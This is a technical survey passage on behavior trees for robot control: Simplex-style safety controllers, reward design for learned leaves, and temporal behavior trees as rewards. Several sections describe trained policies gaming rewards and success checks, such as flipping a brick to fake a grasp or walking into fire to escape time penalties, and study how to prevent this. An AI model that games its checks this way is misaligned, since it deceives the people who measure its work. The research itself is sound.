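The worked example is a cart on a track with a freely swinging pole attached. The controller can accelerate the cart by at most *u*ₘ in either direction and has to swing the pole from hanging to upright, with the cart at rest in the middle of the track. For the model-based controller, Sprague and Ögren use one that Srinivasan and colleagues published in 2002. It balances the pole from any starting state. If the pole starts at rest and hanging, it keeps the cart within a distance *y*ₘ = π²(π + *u*ₘ) of the middle. For *u*ₘ = 1, this is about 40.9 in the model's scaled units.

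The network has no such limit, so the safety controller must step in while the cart can still brake. Suppose the cart accelerates from the middle at full force up to a position *y*₁ and then brakes at full force, stopping exactly at *y*ₘ. Acceleration gives *v*₁² = 2*u*ₘ*y*₁, and braking gives *v*₁² = 2*u*ₘ(*y*ₘ − *y*₁). The two agree if

*y*₁ = *y*ₘ/2 and *v*₁ = √(*u*ₘ*y*ₘ).

The network may therefore operate only in the middle half of the track and at speeds up to *v*₁. For *u*ₘ = 1, these limits are 20.4 units to either side of the center and a speed of 6.4. The model-based controller may use the whole track. The margin is just large enough for the cart to stop in time, so if the safety controller reacts 0.1 time units late to a cart at top speed, the cart stops at least 0.6 units past the end of the track.

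The network learned by imitation, not by reinforcement learning. Sprague and Ögren computed minimum-effort swing-ups (α = 0) and took from them 354,918 states, each paired with its optimal command. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 50 nodes each to reproduce the commands. Its mean squared error was 0.00214 on the 90% of the data used for training and 0.00227 on the rest, or a typical error of about 0.05 in the command. For the budget they used α = 1 instead, so the network, though trained to save effort, must hand over control if it takes too long.

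These errors show how well the network copies optimal commands in states along optimal runs. They do not show that it can swing up a pole, because its own small errors carry the cart into other states. The final version reports no runs of the complete tree. An earlier version does, for the standard swing-up:

| Controller | Time (s) | Total force over time (N·s) |
|---|---|---|
| Computed optimum | 10.249 | 3.696 |
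| Network alone | 10.253 | 3.734 |
| Model-based controller alone | 20.161 | 8.402 |
| Complete tree | 14.785 | 4.479 |

The tree used 47% less force than the hand-built controller and 21% more than the optimum. It was 4.5 seconds slower than the network alone, probably because the model-based controller always takes over near the goal in that version. One simulated run had a time limit of 10 seconds, slightly less than the network needs. In another, the safety controller took over at 4 units from the middle, whereas *y*ₘ in the proof is always more than 31. The simulations show that the three controllers can work together, but they did not test the margins in the proof.

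The proof for the pendulum has its own weakness. The small region *S*₁′ contains only states with the cart at rest in the middle and the pole hanging still, but the safety controller steers the cart and ignores the pole. Because the model has no friction, a swinging pole keeps swinging after the cart has stopped, so the rescue never ends and no finite τ₁ exists.

The earlier version hands over as soon as the cart is nearly at rest in the middle, whatever the pole is doing. The model-based controller still balances the pole from there, but the bound *y*ₘ on how much track it uses assumes the pole is at rest. A full proof would need a bound for a swinging pole or a safety controller that also steadies the pole.

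The other weakness is that the unsafe region is too small. It leaves out the state where the cart is at 90% of *y*ₘ and moving outward at 90% of *v*₁, even though the cart then needs 40% of *y*ₘ to stop and has only 10% left. The network cannot drive the cart into this state, because the safety controller brakes earlier, but the theorem's guarantee of recovery covers every starting state outside *O*.

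### A guarantee that does not depend on the network

If α is above 0, the bound does not depend on what the network does. Even if the network output random commands, the robot would still stay out of *O* and arrive within *T* + τ₁ + τ₅. Both guarantees also hold while the network is training inside the tree.

The guarantee therefore comes from the two hand-built controllers and the clock, and adding the network weakens it. Without the network, the platform robot would need at most 45 seconds, five for a rescue and 40 for the crossing. With the network, the limit is 105 seconds. The network may improve performance on a typical run, but only measurements can show whether it does. Giving the network a shorter time budget lowers the guaranteed maximum time, but it also cuts off a good network that needs a little longer.

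The guarantee also covers only *O* and *G*, which matters when the subtree is part of a larger tree. The old leaf stayed inside *B*₅, but the new subtree is only known to stay outside *O*, and the set of states outside *O* may be much larger than *B*₅. If the platform robot carries a box, the hand-built controller may provably keep it in the gripper, while the network may drop it and undo the progress of an earlier leaf. To rule this out, the designer has to add "box dropped" to *O*, and then needs a safety controller that can prevent the drop from every state outside *O*.

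### The older Simplex architecture

Control engineers separated trusted from untrusted controllers well before behavior trees reached robotics. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the Simplex architecture to about twenty years earlier. In this architecture, a complex advanced controller runs the system, and a decision module switches to a simple, verified baseline controller when safety is at risk, so the system stays safe even if the advanced controller has bugs.

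Simplex's baseline controller corresponds to the safety controller in the tree, and its decision module to the choice of *S*₁. Simplex treats unavoidable accidents more explicitly. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls states admissible if they satisfy the safety constraints, and recoverable if the baseline controller can also keep the system safe from then on. These two sets are the same under the assumption that the safety controller can recover from every state outside *O*.

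In traditional Simplex, one dangerous command from the advanced controller hands control to the baseline controller permanently, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. The two controllers therefore cannot alternate, and the system needs no budget. The tree lets the network try again after each rescue, which makes more use of a network that is usually good, but it needs the clock to end the attempts. Phan and colleagues also return control to the network, and they retrain it in the meantime.

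Simplex aims at safety, but the tree also has a model-based controller that brings the robot to its goal. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) presents a method for preserving a goal-reaching guarantee. At each step, the method uses a learned estimate of future reward and a random draw to choose between a trained policy and a fallback policy that provably reaches the goal. Under the paper's assumptions, the combined policy inherits this guarantee from the fallback, but the method does not detect or prevent unsafe states.

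Both trusted controllers in the tree need proofs before the robot runs. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace the advance proof for the baseline controller. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoid collisions, even though the networks occasionally output unsafe commands. Similar checks could relax the proof requirement for the tree's safety controller, but the model-based controller would still need a proof that it reaches the goal.

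## How is a leaf policy trained from the tree's conditions, and how can it game them?

A learned leaf with no hand-built controller behind it must be trained both to reach its postcondition and to preserve the tree's earlier progress. The tree's conditions supply most of what a learning algorithm needs for this.

### Turning a leaf into a training problem

Pereira and Engel (2015), in *A Framework for Constrained and Adaptive Behavior-Based Agents*, proposed an early kind of learned leaf, the "learning action node". The designer picks its states, actions and reward by hand. In their example, an agent moves through burning rooms and must learn which of three extinguishers works on which of three types of fire. The state is the type of fire, the action is the choice of extinguisher, and the reward is +10 if the fire goes out and −10 if it does not.

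Pereira and Engel treat such a leaf as an option. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, this is a policy with its own starting states and stopping rule, which a higher-level policy uses like a single action. They let the option start in any state. The tree allows a narrower and more useful definition, because it determines when the leaf runs:

- **Start states.** A leaf runs only in its operating region, so its training episodes should begin there. Rietz and colleagues train the leaves in the order in which the task progresses, and use the finished ones to bring the robot to the next leaf's starting states. Grasp then learns from the positions in which Move really stops. If the designer later retrains Move, those positions change, and Grasp may need more training too.
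- **Reward.** The leaf earns a reward when its postcondition becomes true. Designers often add smaller rewards for progress. In the warehouse of Rietz and colleagues, for example, Place earns reward as the box gets closer to its target position.
- **End of the episode.** An episode ends when the leaf succeeds or fails, when another branch preempts it, or when time runs out.

Whether a policy learns at all can depend on its start states. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another, with a reward only for the finished stack. The arm made no progress when episodes started with both bricks on the table. When episodes started at random points along the path of an already trained controller, every training run succeeded within a million steps.

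The learning algorithm counts all reward after the end of an episode as zero. This is harmless when the episode ends in success, but it can produce unintended behavior when the episode ends in preemption.

### A reward with three constants

Kartašev, Salér and Ögren (2021), in *Improving the Performance of Backward Chained Behavior Trees that use Reinforcement Learning*, turn the two requirements of Ögren's 2020 convergence proof, on postconditions and active constraint conditions (ACCs), into a reward. For a step into a new state, the reward is

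- *M*ₚ if the postcondition holds in the new state,
- *M*_ACC if the new state violates at least one ACC,
- *M*ₜ in all other cases,

with *M*ₚ ≫ 0 > *M*ₜ > *M*_ACC. The leaf thus earns a large reward for finishing, pays a small cost for each ordinary step and pays more for each step that violates an ACC. The episode ends when the leaf reaches its postcondition, when the agent dies or at a time limit. In one variant, an ACC violation also ends it.

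Their example is an agent in the video game Minecraft that has to avoid fire and hostile creatures and find something to eat. A simplified version of its tree is:

```
Sequence
├── Fallback
│   ├── Safe from fire?
│   └── Escape from fire
├── Fallback
│   ├── Safe from hostiles?
│   └── Defeat hostile
└── Fallback
    ├── Not hungry?
    └── Sequence
        ├── Fallback
        │   ├── Has food?
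        │   └── Sequence
        │       ├── Fallback
        │       │   ├── Has sword?
        │       │   └── Craft sword
        │       ├── Fallback
        │       │   ├── Close to cow?
        │       │   └── Chase cow
        │       └── Kill cow
        └── Eat
```

The postcondition of Chase cow is "close to cow". Its ACCs are "safe from fire", "safe from hostiles" and "has sword". The agent also needed materials and a crafting table to make the sword, but these are not ACCs, because it can lose them without having to return to an earlier step.

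Suppose there is a fire between the agent and the cow. If the "Chase cow" policy has learned only to reach the cow, it moves the agent toward the fire, "Escape from fire" moves the agent back, and the two can alternate forever, like the battery robot's leaves at the charger.

### A penalty sets a price

Let *M*ₚ = 100 and *M*ₜ = −1. The agent can reach the cow in 10 steps, two of which are in the fire, or take a clean detour of 40 steps. Without discounting, and if fire does not end the episode, the two routes return:

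- short route with *M*_ACC = −10: 100 − 7 × 1 − 2 × 10 = 73
- detour: 100 − 39 × 1 = 61

In both cases the last step earns *M*ₚ and no time cost. Training therefore favors the route through the fire, although the reward penalizes it. If the penalty is *P* per violating step, that route returns 93 − 2*P*, so the detour returns more only when *P* exceeds 16.

Discounting raises this threshold because it makes the later arrival worth less. With γ = 0.99 and the fire on the fifth and sixth steps, *P* must exceed about 26.

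The penalty must be much larger when a violation is only a risk. Suppose a route along the edge of the fire is 30 steps shorter than a detour but carries a 5% risk of a single violating step. With *M*_ACC = −10, the risk lowers the return by less than half a point on average, so the shorter route is still better. The detour becomes better only if the penalty is above 601.

An experiment in *Designing Behavior Trees from Goal-Oriented LTLf Formulas* (2023) shows a related effect in a behavior tree. An agent on a grid has to fetch cheese and bring it home without stepping into a fire, and its moves sometimes go in an unintended direction. When each ordinary step carried a large penalty, the agent's success rate fell as its moves became less reliable, probably because the penalty made a short route past the fire worth the risk.

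When the full tree runs, it preempts Chase cow at the first violating step and starts Escape from fire, so the leaf never takes a second step in the fire. If training doesn't end the episode at that step, it assigns a penalty to a route through the fire that the tree would always interrupt.

### Ending the episode opens another loophole

Kartašev and colleagues therefore also try ending the episode when an ACC fails, without resetting the game. The rest of the tree first resolves the problem, and the next training episode starts wherever that leaves the agent, so the leaf trains on the states it will encounter later.

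This removes the incentive to take the short route. If the fire is on the fifth step, the agent loses one point on each of the first four steps, incurs the violation penalty on the fifth, and never receives the 100 points. With *M*_ACC = −10 its total is −14, compared with 61 for the detour. Even with no penalty for the violation, its total is −4.

But now a violation also stops the time cost. Suppose an episode lasts at most 200 steps and the cow may be out of reach. An unsuccessful chase costs 200 points, while an agent that steps straight into a nearby fire loses only 10. If a chase succeeds with probability *q*, and a successful one takes 40 steps, its expected return is

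61*q* − 200(1 − *q*) = 261*q* − 200.

This is below −10 whenever *q* is less than about 73%, so a policy that would catch the cow in 70% of its attempts scores better by this measure if it walks into the fire immediately.

To close the loophole, the penalty for a violation has to exceed the total of the −1 rewards that the agent could avoid by it, which here is 200 points. With γ = 0.99, a penalty above 100 is enough, since an endless series of −1 rewards is then worth −100. The agent's death needs such a penalty too. In the definition by Kartašev and colleagues, death ends the episode without one, so the agent can also avoid further −1 rewards by dying.

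Another solution is to drop the time penalty and cap the other penalties. *RoboHarness-RL* (2026) trains robot policies with a reward of 1 for success, minus a penalty of at most 0.5 for stalling. Every successful episode earns at least 0.5 and every failed one at most 0, so giving up early never scores higher than succeeding. A capped penalty would be a poor choice for an ACC, however, because an episode that violated the ACC and reached the postcondition would always score higher than one that ran out of time without violating it.

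### The Minecraft experiment

Kartašev and colleagues trained Chase cow and Defeat hostile in Project Malmö, Microsoft's Minecraft-based research platform. They trained each policy for 2 million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. All versions used *M*ₚ = 1000 and *M*ₜ = −0.1 but differed in the penalty and in whether a violation ended the episode.

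The complete tree then ran for 1000 episodes in each of two scenarios. In the first, the agent starts near a hostile creature and is not hungry, so it needs only Defeat hostile. In the second, it starts hungry but out of danger and has to get to a cow.

| Training | *M*_ACC | Scenario 1: episodes with a violation | Scenario 1: mean steps to finish | Scenario 2: episodes with a violation | Scenario 2: mean steps to finish |
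|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcondition only | 0 | 20.8% | 446 | 100% | 952 |
| Penalty | −10 | 5.6% | 422 | 18.6% | 303 |
| Episode ends | 0 | 3.4% | 437 | 1.1% | 184 |
| Penalty and episode ends | −1000 | 2.9% | 460 | 0.0% | 176 |

In the first scenario, ACC-based training reduced violations but barely changed the time to finish. The agent could step out of the fire almost at once, and even the policy trained only on its postcondition averaged 2 steps in violation per episode. The policy with the fewest violations was also the slowest.

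In the second scenario, the differences were large. The policy trained only on its postcondition spent 790 of its 952 steps in violation. Kartašev and colleagues explain that the agent came too close to a hostile creature, which attacked it, and the fight delayed it. The best version finished more than five times as fast. ACC-based rewards therefore help most where a violation takes a long time to repair.

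It is somewhat unclear which violations the researchers counted. The notes under both results tables name "safe from fire" as the violated condition, but the explanation for the second scenario concerns hostile creatures, which fits hundreds of violating steps much better.

The two versions with *M*_ACC = 0 also break the rule that *M*_ACC must be lower than *M*ₜ. Taken literally, they would give a reward of 0 for a step in the fire and −0.1 for a step outside it, so the baseline would have a small incentive to stay in the fire. Over 790 steps, the difference adds up to 79 points, compared with 1000 for success.

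The penalty of −10 was probably too small. Kartašev and colleagues used the default settings of the Stable-Baselines3 library, whose default discount factor for PPO is 0.99. If they kept it, each step of delay takes about 1% off the 1000 points for success, or up to 10 points, which is a hundred times *M*ₜ. For the 10-step and 40-step routes above, the penalty would then have to exceed about 126 per violating step.

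They did not want to raise the penalty much, because a leaf that stays in violation receives it at every step, and very large totals can make training unstable. If the episode ends at the first violation, the leaf receives the penalty only once, so they could use −1000. A leaf would need 10,000 ordinary steps to lose as much reward, so this version also closes the loophole of giving up early. The version that ends the episode without a penalty leaves the loophole open, but these tasks were easy enough that trying earned more reward than giving up.

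Rietz and colleagues later tested a similar penalty in their warehouse. It raised the success rate from 78% to 83% and cut the share of episodes in which the robot lost its item from 55% to 14%. However, the robot came too close to the forklift in 43% of episodes, up from 38%. Their own method, which blocks actions that would undo progress, reached a 93% success rate.

These measured improvements do not satisfy the conditions of the convergence theorem, because a leaf trained with a finite penalty may leave its convergence set whenever the reward outweighs the penalty. Even the strictest Minecraft version violated an ACC in 2.9% of the episodes in the first scenario.

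### When the condition is true but the task is not done

So far, the leaf has exploited the balance between rewards and penalties, and its conditions have meant what the designer intended. A leaf can also earn the full reward by making its postcondition true in a way the designer did not foresee. In this case, the program computes the condition correctly from the true state, but the condition does not capture the task.

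Popov and colleagues encountered a well-known case of a policy gaming a condition while designing rewards for their Lego task. Their arm earned a reward of 0.25 for a grasp, 1 for a finished stack and, in some versions, 0.125 for reaching the brick. They counted a brick as grasped if it was at least 3 cm above the table, reasoning that the arm had to be holding it at that height. In one version, the program measured the height at the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. If that point is on the underside, for example, turning the brick upside down raises the point by the brick's full height while the brick stays on the table.

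In one of two other failures they report, the arm learned a grasp from which it could not stack the brick. A tree with separate Grasp and Stack leaves can have the same problem, because "object in gripper" may be true in states from which Stack cannot succeed.

In the other failure, the arm kept holding the brick because stacking it meant losing the grasping reward before earning the stacking reward. An agent that collects 0.25 per step for another 100 steps gets 25 points, far more than a single bonus of 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation with Concept Networks* (2017) avoids this by making the success bonus larger than the total reward the agent could collect by staying in the best unfinished state until time runs out. In a tree, the leaf's episode ends as soon as its postcondition holds, so the agent has no incentive to linger in that state. But the problem can return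 inside a leaf that is rewarded for partial progress.

Recent evidence suggests that such gaps in conditions are common. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the success checks of 142 tasks in three simulated robot benchmarks. A language model compared each task's instruction with the code of its check, looked for states where the two might disagree, and built those states in the simulator. Another model then judged images of the scene without seeing the code. Two human annotators confirmed all 61 remaining defects, which affected 49 tasks. The check accepted an unfinished task in 40 cases and rejected a finished one in 21.

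Several checks for whether the robot had released an object used the command sent to the gripper, not the state of its fingers. In one test, a robot had to place a computer mouse on a stand. The check returned success as soon as the program told the gripper to open, while the mouse was still in the gripper 21 cm above the stand. Another check counted a bottle as shaken once the robot had lifted it 3 cm.

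Existing policies do end up in such states. In a bell-pressing task, the policy X-VLA passed the original check in 95% of its runs but often stopped with the gripper above the bell. When Song and colleagues required contact, its success rate fell to 20%. The success rate of another policy, π₀.₅, fell to zero, while that of a third, LingBot-VA, did not change.

Song and colleagues used these policies as they were, without training any of them against the checks. Their results therefore show that policies reach the loopholes, but not that training on a reward caused this.

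However, training against such checks is already common. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) describe several methods whose only reward is a simulator's success check. They warn that a policy can learn to satisfy the check without doing the task, but say researchers have so far demonstrated this for language models and not for robot policies. The flipped brick is an older robot example, although the faulty condition was only part of the reward.

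*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behavior in trained systems and distinguishes policies that exploit a flawed reward from policies that break the intended limits of their environment. A leaf policy may exploit a badly written postcondition, or it may use a simulator bug to satisfy a well-written one. Better conditions help only with the first problem.

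None of these documented cases involves a behavior tree. The closest is a remark by Rietz and colleagues that a Place controller trained without constraints "might learn" to complete its subtask by dropping the item from an unsafe height. They offer this to explain why the controller ran out of time when they blocked such actions after training, but do not report observing it. But a tree's conditions are the same kind of test as those in the benchmarks, so there is no reason to expect them to be immune to gaming.

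### Stronger postconditions

The most direct remedy is to require more of the leaf before rewarding it. *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (2021) describes a stacking reward whose last stage requires the gripper to move away and leave the stack standing, so a robot that holds the upper object in place cannot earn that stage's reward.

Song and colleagues repaired their faulty checks in three steps. They measured the physical state, such as the force between fingers and object, instead of a command. They matched the conditions to the instruction, adding missing ones and removing those the instruction did not mention. Finally, they required success to last for one second, because one original check had accepted a stack of blocks that was already falling over.

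The last repair is hard to fit into a behavior tree. A falling stack can look correct for one tick, so the condition needs a timer, which must be part of the state, as the battery robot's charging flag is. Checking that a bottle has been shaken also requires memory, since a shaken bottle may look the same as an unshaken one.

Strengthening a postcondition can also make it too strict. In one of the benchmarks, a stapler placed on its mat as instructed failed the check because it was 5 degrees off an angle the instruction did not mention. In a tree, such a condition keeps the leaf running after its task is done, and the branches that depend on the leaf never start. If the condition is also the leaf's reward, training pushes the policy toward the extra requirement and away from good solutions.

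Even a well-chosen postcondition closes only the loopholes somebody has thought of. Song and colleagues checked their repairs against 1,233 demonstrations and the states in which they had found the 61 defects, but a policy in training visits many other states.

### Conditions that must hold throughout

A postcondition doesn't constrain what the robot does on the way, so the designer can add conditions that must hold until the end. The ACCs protect earlier progress this way, and for Place the designer could add "item below 5 cm when released". These conditions protect only what someone has specified, so a robot that carries a cup to the table with "cup in gripper" as its ACC can spill the coffee without violating it.

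A broad rule such as "nothing else may move" would cover more, but it can reject successful runs. *CriticHack* (2026) tested such a rule where the robot could earn reward from a learned video model by moving the wrong object. The rule cancelled the reward whenever any unnamed object moved, and it failed in a task with drawers because successful runs also nudged the neighboring drawers.

A better solution was to remove the benefit of moving the wrong object. After each attempt, the training program copied the final state of the simulation, put every object the task didn't name back in its original place, and scored the result. In one stacking task, three training runs with this reward ended with no wrong-object stacks and raised the success rate from 19% to 82%. The method needs a simulator that can put objects back, and it ignores damage to them, so a robot isn't penalized for knocking over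 a vase on the way to the right block.

### Checks that the training does not use

The designer can also keep some tests out of the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to record measures of actual task performance separately from the training reward, because a reward that rises while these measures don't improve is a sign of reward hacking.

With a behavior tree, one such test takes little extra work, because the designer can run the next leaf from the states in which the trained leaf stops. If Grasp always returns Success but Stack often fails afterward, the postcondition of Grasp is probably too weak. This test would catch the unsuitable grasp that Popov and colleagues found. It cannot check the last leaf in a task, which has no successor, or show whether the root condition describes what the designer wants.

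The tests also have to evaluate each leaf separately. When Song and colleagues rescored X-VLA's runs with the repaired checks, its average success rate across the benchmark fell by only 3.4 percentage points, even though most of its successes on the bell task no longer counted. An average over a large tree can hide a failing leaf in the same way.

A separate test helps only if its errors differ from the reward's. If both rely on the gripper command, both will count the mouse as placed even when it is in the air. A designer who keeps adjusting the reward until the policy passes the test is in effect training on the test, and then needs a new one.

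## Can the whole tree serve as the reward function?

A leaf that is rewarded for meeting its own postcondition can succeed while the task as a whole fails. A designer can instead use the tree to compute one reward for a whole run of the task, which replaces the separate rewards for each leaf. This works only if that reward contains enough information to learn from.

### Success or Failure as the only feedback

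In the simplest version, the learning program runs the tree and bases the reward on the status that the root returns at the end of an episode. *Designing Behavior Trees from Goal-Oriented LTLf Formulas* comes close to this. Its trees come from formulas in finite-trace linear temporal logic (LTLf), a formal language for describing how a finite run unfolds, with operators such as "finally" (at some later time), "globally" (at every time) and "until". For a restricted class of formulas, an algorithm turns each task into a subtree much like those in a backward chained tree.

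Whenever such a tree returns Success, the run provably satisfies the formula. The reverse is not true, because a run can also fail by reaching the time limit one step from the goal. The guarantee also covers only what the formula states. In the cheese-and-fire grid mentioned earlier, the printed formula for the way home does not forbid fire while the mouse is moving, probably by oversight, so a mouse that walked home through the fire would satisfy it.

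The grid has 16 cells, and the tree has two learned leaves, one for fetching the cheese and one for returning home. Each leaf is a table with a probability for every move in every cell, all equal at the start. After an episode of *m* steps, the program adds 0.9^(*m*−*t*) to the probability of the move made at step *t* if the tree succeeded, or subtracts it if the tree failed, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The last move gets a weight of 1, and a move 20 steps earlier gets 0.12. The cheese leaf learns from the status of its own subtree, so the feedback is slightly finer than the root's status.

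The rule as printed stops working at the first failure. The last move had a probability of 0.25, so subtracting 1 leaves −0.75. The four values in that cell then sum to zero, and no rescaling can make them sum to 1. The program must have handled negative values in some other way.

The researchers trained the leaves for 200 episodes of at most 50 steps and repeated the training 50 times. They report the results only as plots. The learned policies succeeded more often in tests than during training, and more often than policies computed from rewards that were poorly suited to the goal. The status can therefore replace a poorly chosen reward, but the experiment does not show that it works as well as a good one.

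Rewarding an agent only for completing the task fails on slightly harder tasks. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, 2026) includes a baseline that gives a reward of 1 for completion and nothing otherwise. On a 5 × 5 grid, this was enough for the agent to learn to reach a single cell. When the agent had to visit a red cell and then a blue one, the trained policies succeeded in 2% of test episodes, and when it had to do so three times in a row, they never succeeded.

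### Scoring a recorded run

A number that measures how close a failed run came to success would give the learning algorithm more information. *Temporal Behavior Trees* (Schirmer, Singh and colleagues, 2024) provides one. A temporal behavior tree keeps the sequence, fallback and parallel nodes but has a formula at each leaf instead of an action or condition. A program applies the tree to a recorded run, called a trace. The tree does not control the robot.

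The formulas are written in signal temporal logic (STL), which expresses conditions on numerical signals over time. Each formula gives a run a robustness score. The score's sign shows whether the run satisfied the formula, and its size shows by how much. At a given moment, the comparison "*x* > 2.5" scores *x* − 2.5. "Eventually" takes the highest score at any moment of the run, and "always" takes the lowest. "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.

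The nodes of the tree combine these scores:

- For a sequence node, the program tries every place to cut the run in two. It scores the first child on the part before the cut and the second child on the part after it, and takes the lower score. The best cut determines the result.
- For a parallel node with a quorum *M*, it scores every child on the whole run and takes the *M*-th highest score.
- For a fallback node, it takes the best score that any child achieves on any final stretch of the run.

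Schirmer and colleagues prove that a run satisfies the tree exactly when its score is at least zero.

Unlike a fallback node used for control, the fallback rule gives the left child no priority and ignores everything before the best-scoring final stretch of the run. If a designer puts "always avoid the fire" under a fallback node, a robot that walks through the fire and ends up outside it gets a positive score, because the last moment alone satisfies the formula.

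The tree notation can express more than STL. For example, STL cannot express "the light is on at every odd step", but a temporal behavior tree can repeatedly cut the run into pairs of steps and check the first step of each. Trees are also often shorter than formulas. "Reach at least three of these five targets" takes one parallel node, whereas a plain formula may have to list all ten combinations of three targets.

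### One score by hand

Suppose a robot moves along a line through the positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, and the task is "reach a position above 2.5, then one below 0.5". The tree is a sequence node with two "eventually" leaves. There are six places to cut the run:

| Before the cut | After the cut | First leaf | Second leaf | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 | −2.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
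| 0, 1 | 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 2 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best cut gives 0.5, so the run satisfies the tree. If the robot stops at 1 on the way back, the second leaf scores at most 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the run scores −0.5. The robot came within half a unit of success, but a plain Failure would be the same result as for a robot that never moved.

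The best cut also shows which part of the run belongs to which leaf, and Schirmer and colleagues call this trace segmentation. They applied it to recordings of 13 people who each flew a simulated drone through six waypoints 25 times. The second leg was the hardest for most pilots, probably because an obstacle stood next to the waypoint.

Segmentation can be ambiguous, though. In the run that stops at 1, a cut after 0, 1, 2 and a cut after 0, 1, 2, 3 both give −0.5. Both leaves appear to have failed under the earlier cut, but only the second does under the later one.

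### From a final score to a reward at every step

A score for the finished run still arrives late. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner therefore score the run so far after every step and reward the change. If Φₜ is the score of the run up to step *t*, the reward is

*r*ₜ = α(γₛΦₜ − Φₜ₋₁),

where α sets the scale and γₛ is a discount factor, which they set to 1 in their main experiments. If a run is still too short to cut, its score counts as 0. With α = 1, the robot on the line earns these rewards:

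| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score so far | 0 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward | | −2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rewards add up to the final score of 0.5 because the intermediate scores cancel. The rewards at individual steps are less informative. Reaching 3 completes the first leaf but gives no reward, because a sequence's score is the lower of its two parts' scores and the second part is still far from its goal.

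Safety formulas cause a bigger problem. "Always stay more than 0.5 from the hazard" takes the lowest score of the run, so after a violation nothing the robot does can raise it. Suppose the full task is a parallel node that requires both this formula and "eventually come within 0.5 of the goal". A robot 3 units from the goal scores −2.5 on the goal leaf. If it passes the hazard at a distance of 0.2, the safety leaf drops to −0.3, but the node still scores −2.5, the lower of the two. The violation does not affect the reward until the robot is within 0.8 units of the goal. From then on, the node's score stays at −0.3 and the robot gets no more reward for approaching the goal.

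Krsmanović and Finkbeiner therefore add a penalty at each step in which the robot violates a safety formula. The penalty equals the current depth of the violation times a factor β. With their β of 0.5, the robot in the example loses 0.15 of reward per step until it leaves the hazard.

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner add another term for parallel nodes that rewards progress on every child. Without it, if the quorum is two out of three, only the second-highest child score counts, and progress on the other two goals earns no reward. The term's potential is zero at the final step, so over a whole episode it adds only a constant that depends on the starting state, and it cannot change which policy is best. However, they switch the term off for parallel nodes that contain a safety formula, and every parallel node in their experiments contains one, so their main results do not test it. When they switched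 it on for comparison, the success rate rose from 0.85 to 0.89 on one task and from 0.64 to 0.70 on another, which is within the noise.

### Training in the order of the tree

Each subtree of a temporal behavior tree is itself a temporal behavior tree with its own score. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner use this to derive a curriculum, a sequence of training stages ordered from easy to hard. Their method, TBTCL, trains a single policy and changes only the subtree that provides the reward between stages.

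Every leaf becomes a stage. Under a sequence node, the stages of the second child start only after the policy has mastered those of the first. A parallel node adds a joint stage once the policy has mastered enough of the node's children, and a fallback node requires the policy to master only one child. The policy moves to the next stage when its average score over the last 80 episodes exceeds 0.05 or its success rate reaches 80%.

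After the last stage, the policy trains on the full tree. If it stalls, the program uses trace segmentation to find the leaf with the lowest scores, excluding safety leaves, and trains the policy on that leaf for up to 30 episodes.

The curriculum is always finite and has no circular dependencies, but Krsmanović and Finkbeiner do not prove that training in this order converges or that the order is best.

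### What the experiments found

They compared TBTCL with several baselines on a discrete grid and on a continuous plane, where a point moves by accelerating. Each method trained with PPO for 2 million steps on 20 random seeds. The table gives the average share of test episodes that satisfied the full tree:

| Method | Grid: one goal | Grid: red, then blue | Grid: patrol | Grid: reach and avoid | Plane: one goal | Plane: reach and avoid |
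|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBTCL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Formula score, no curriculum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Reward from an automaton | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Reward only for completion | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

On the four simpler tasks, the tree performed no better than plain formula shaping, which already solved them. The improvement over rewarding only completion on these tasks came from the score itself.

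On the grid with obstacles, TBTCL's lead of 0.11 is about as large as its standard error, so it may be due to chance. The safety penalty did not contribute to this lead, because a collision ends the episode before the safety formula registers a violation.

The clearest gain is on the plane with hazards, where the full method had a success rate of 0.64. The rate fell to 0.00 without the safety penalty and to 0.37 without the curriculum. Training on the weakest leaf added little, since the rate without it was 0.60.

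The 20 trained policies varied widely around the average of 0.64. Eight satisfied the tree in at least 90% of episodes, two never did, and ten were in between. Segmentation showed that the hazard formula was the most common weak point in all 12 policies below 90%.

The result also depends on the size of the penalty. With β = 0.1 the success rate fell to 0.20, and with β = 1 it was 0.72. The tree specifies that the robot must avoid the hazard, but a person still has to choose the penalty for hitting it, as with leaf policies.

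### High scores and frequent success

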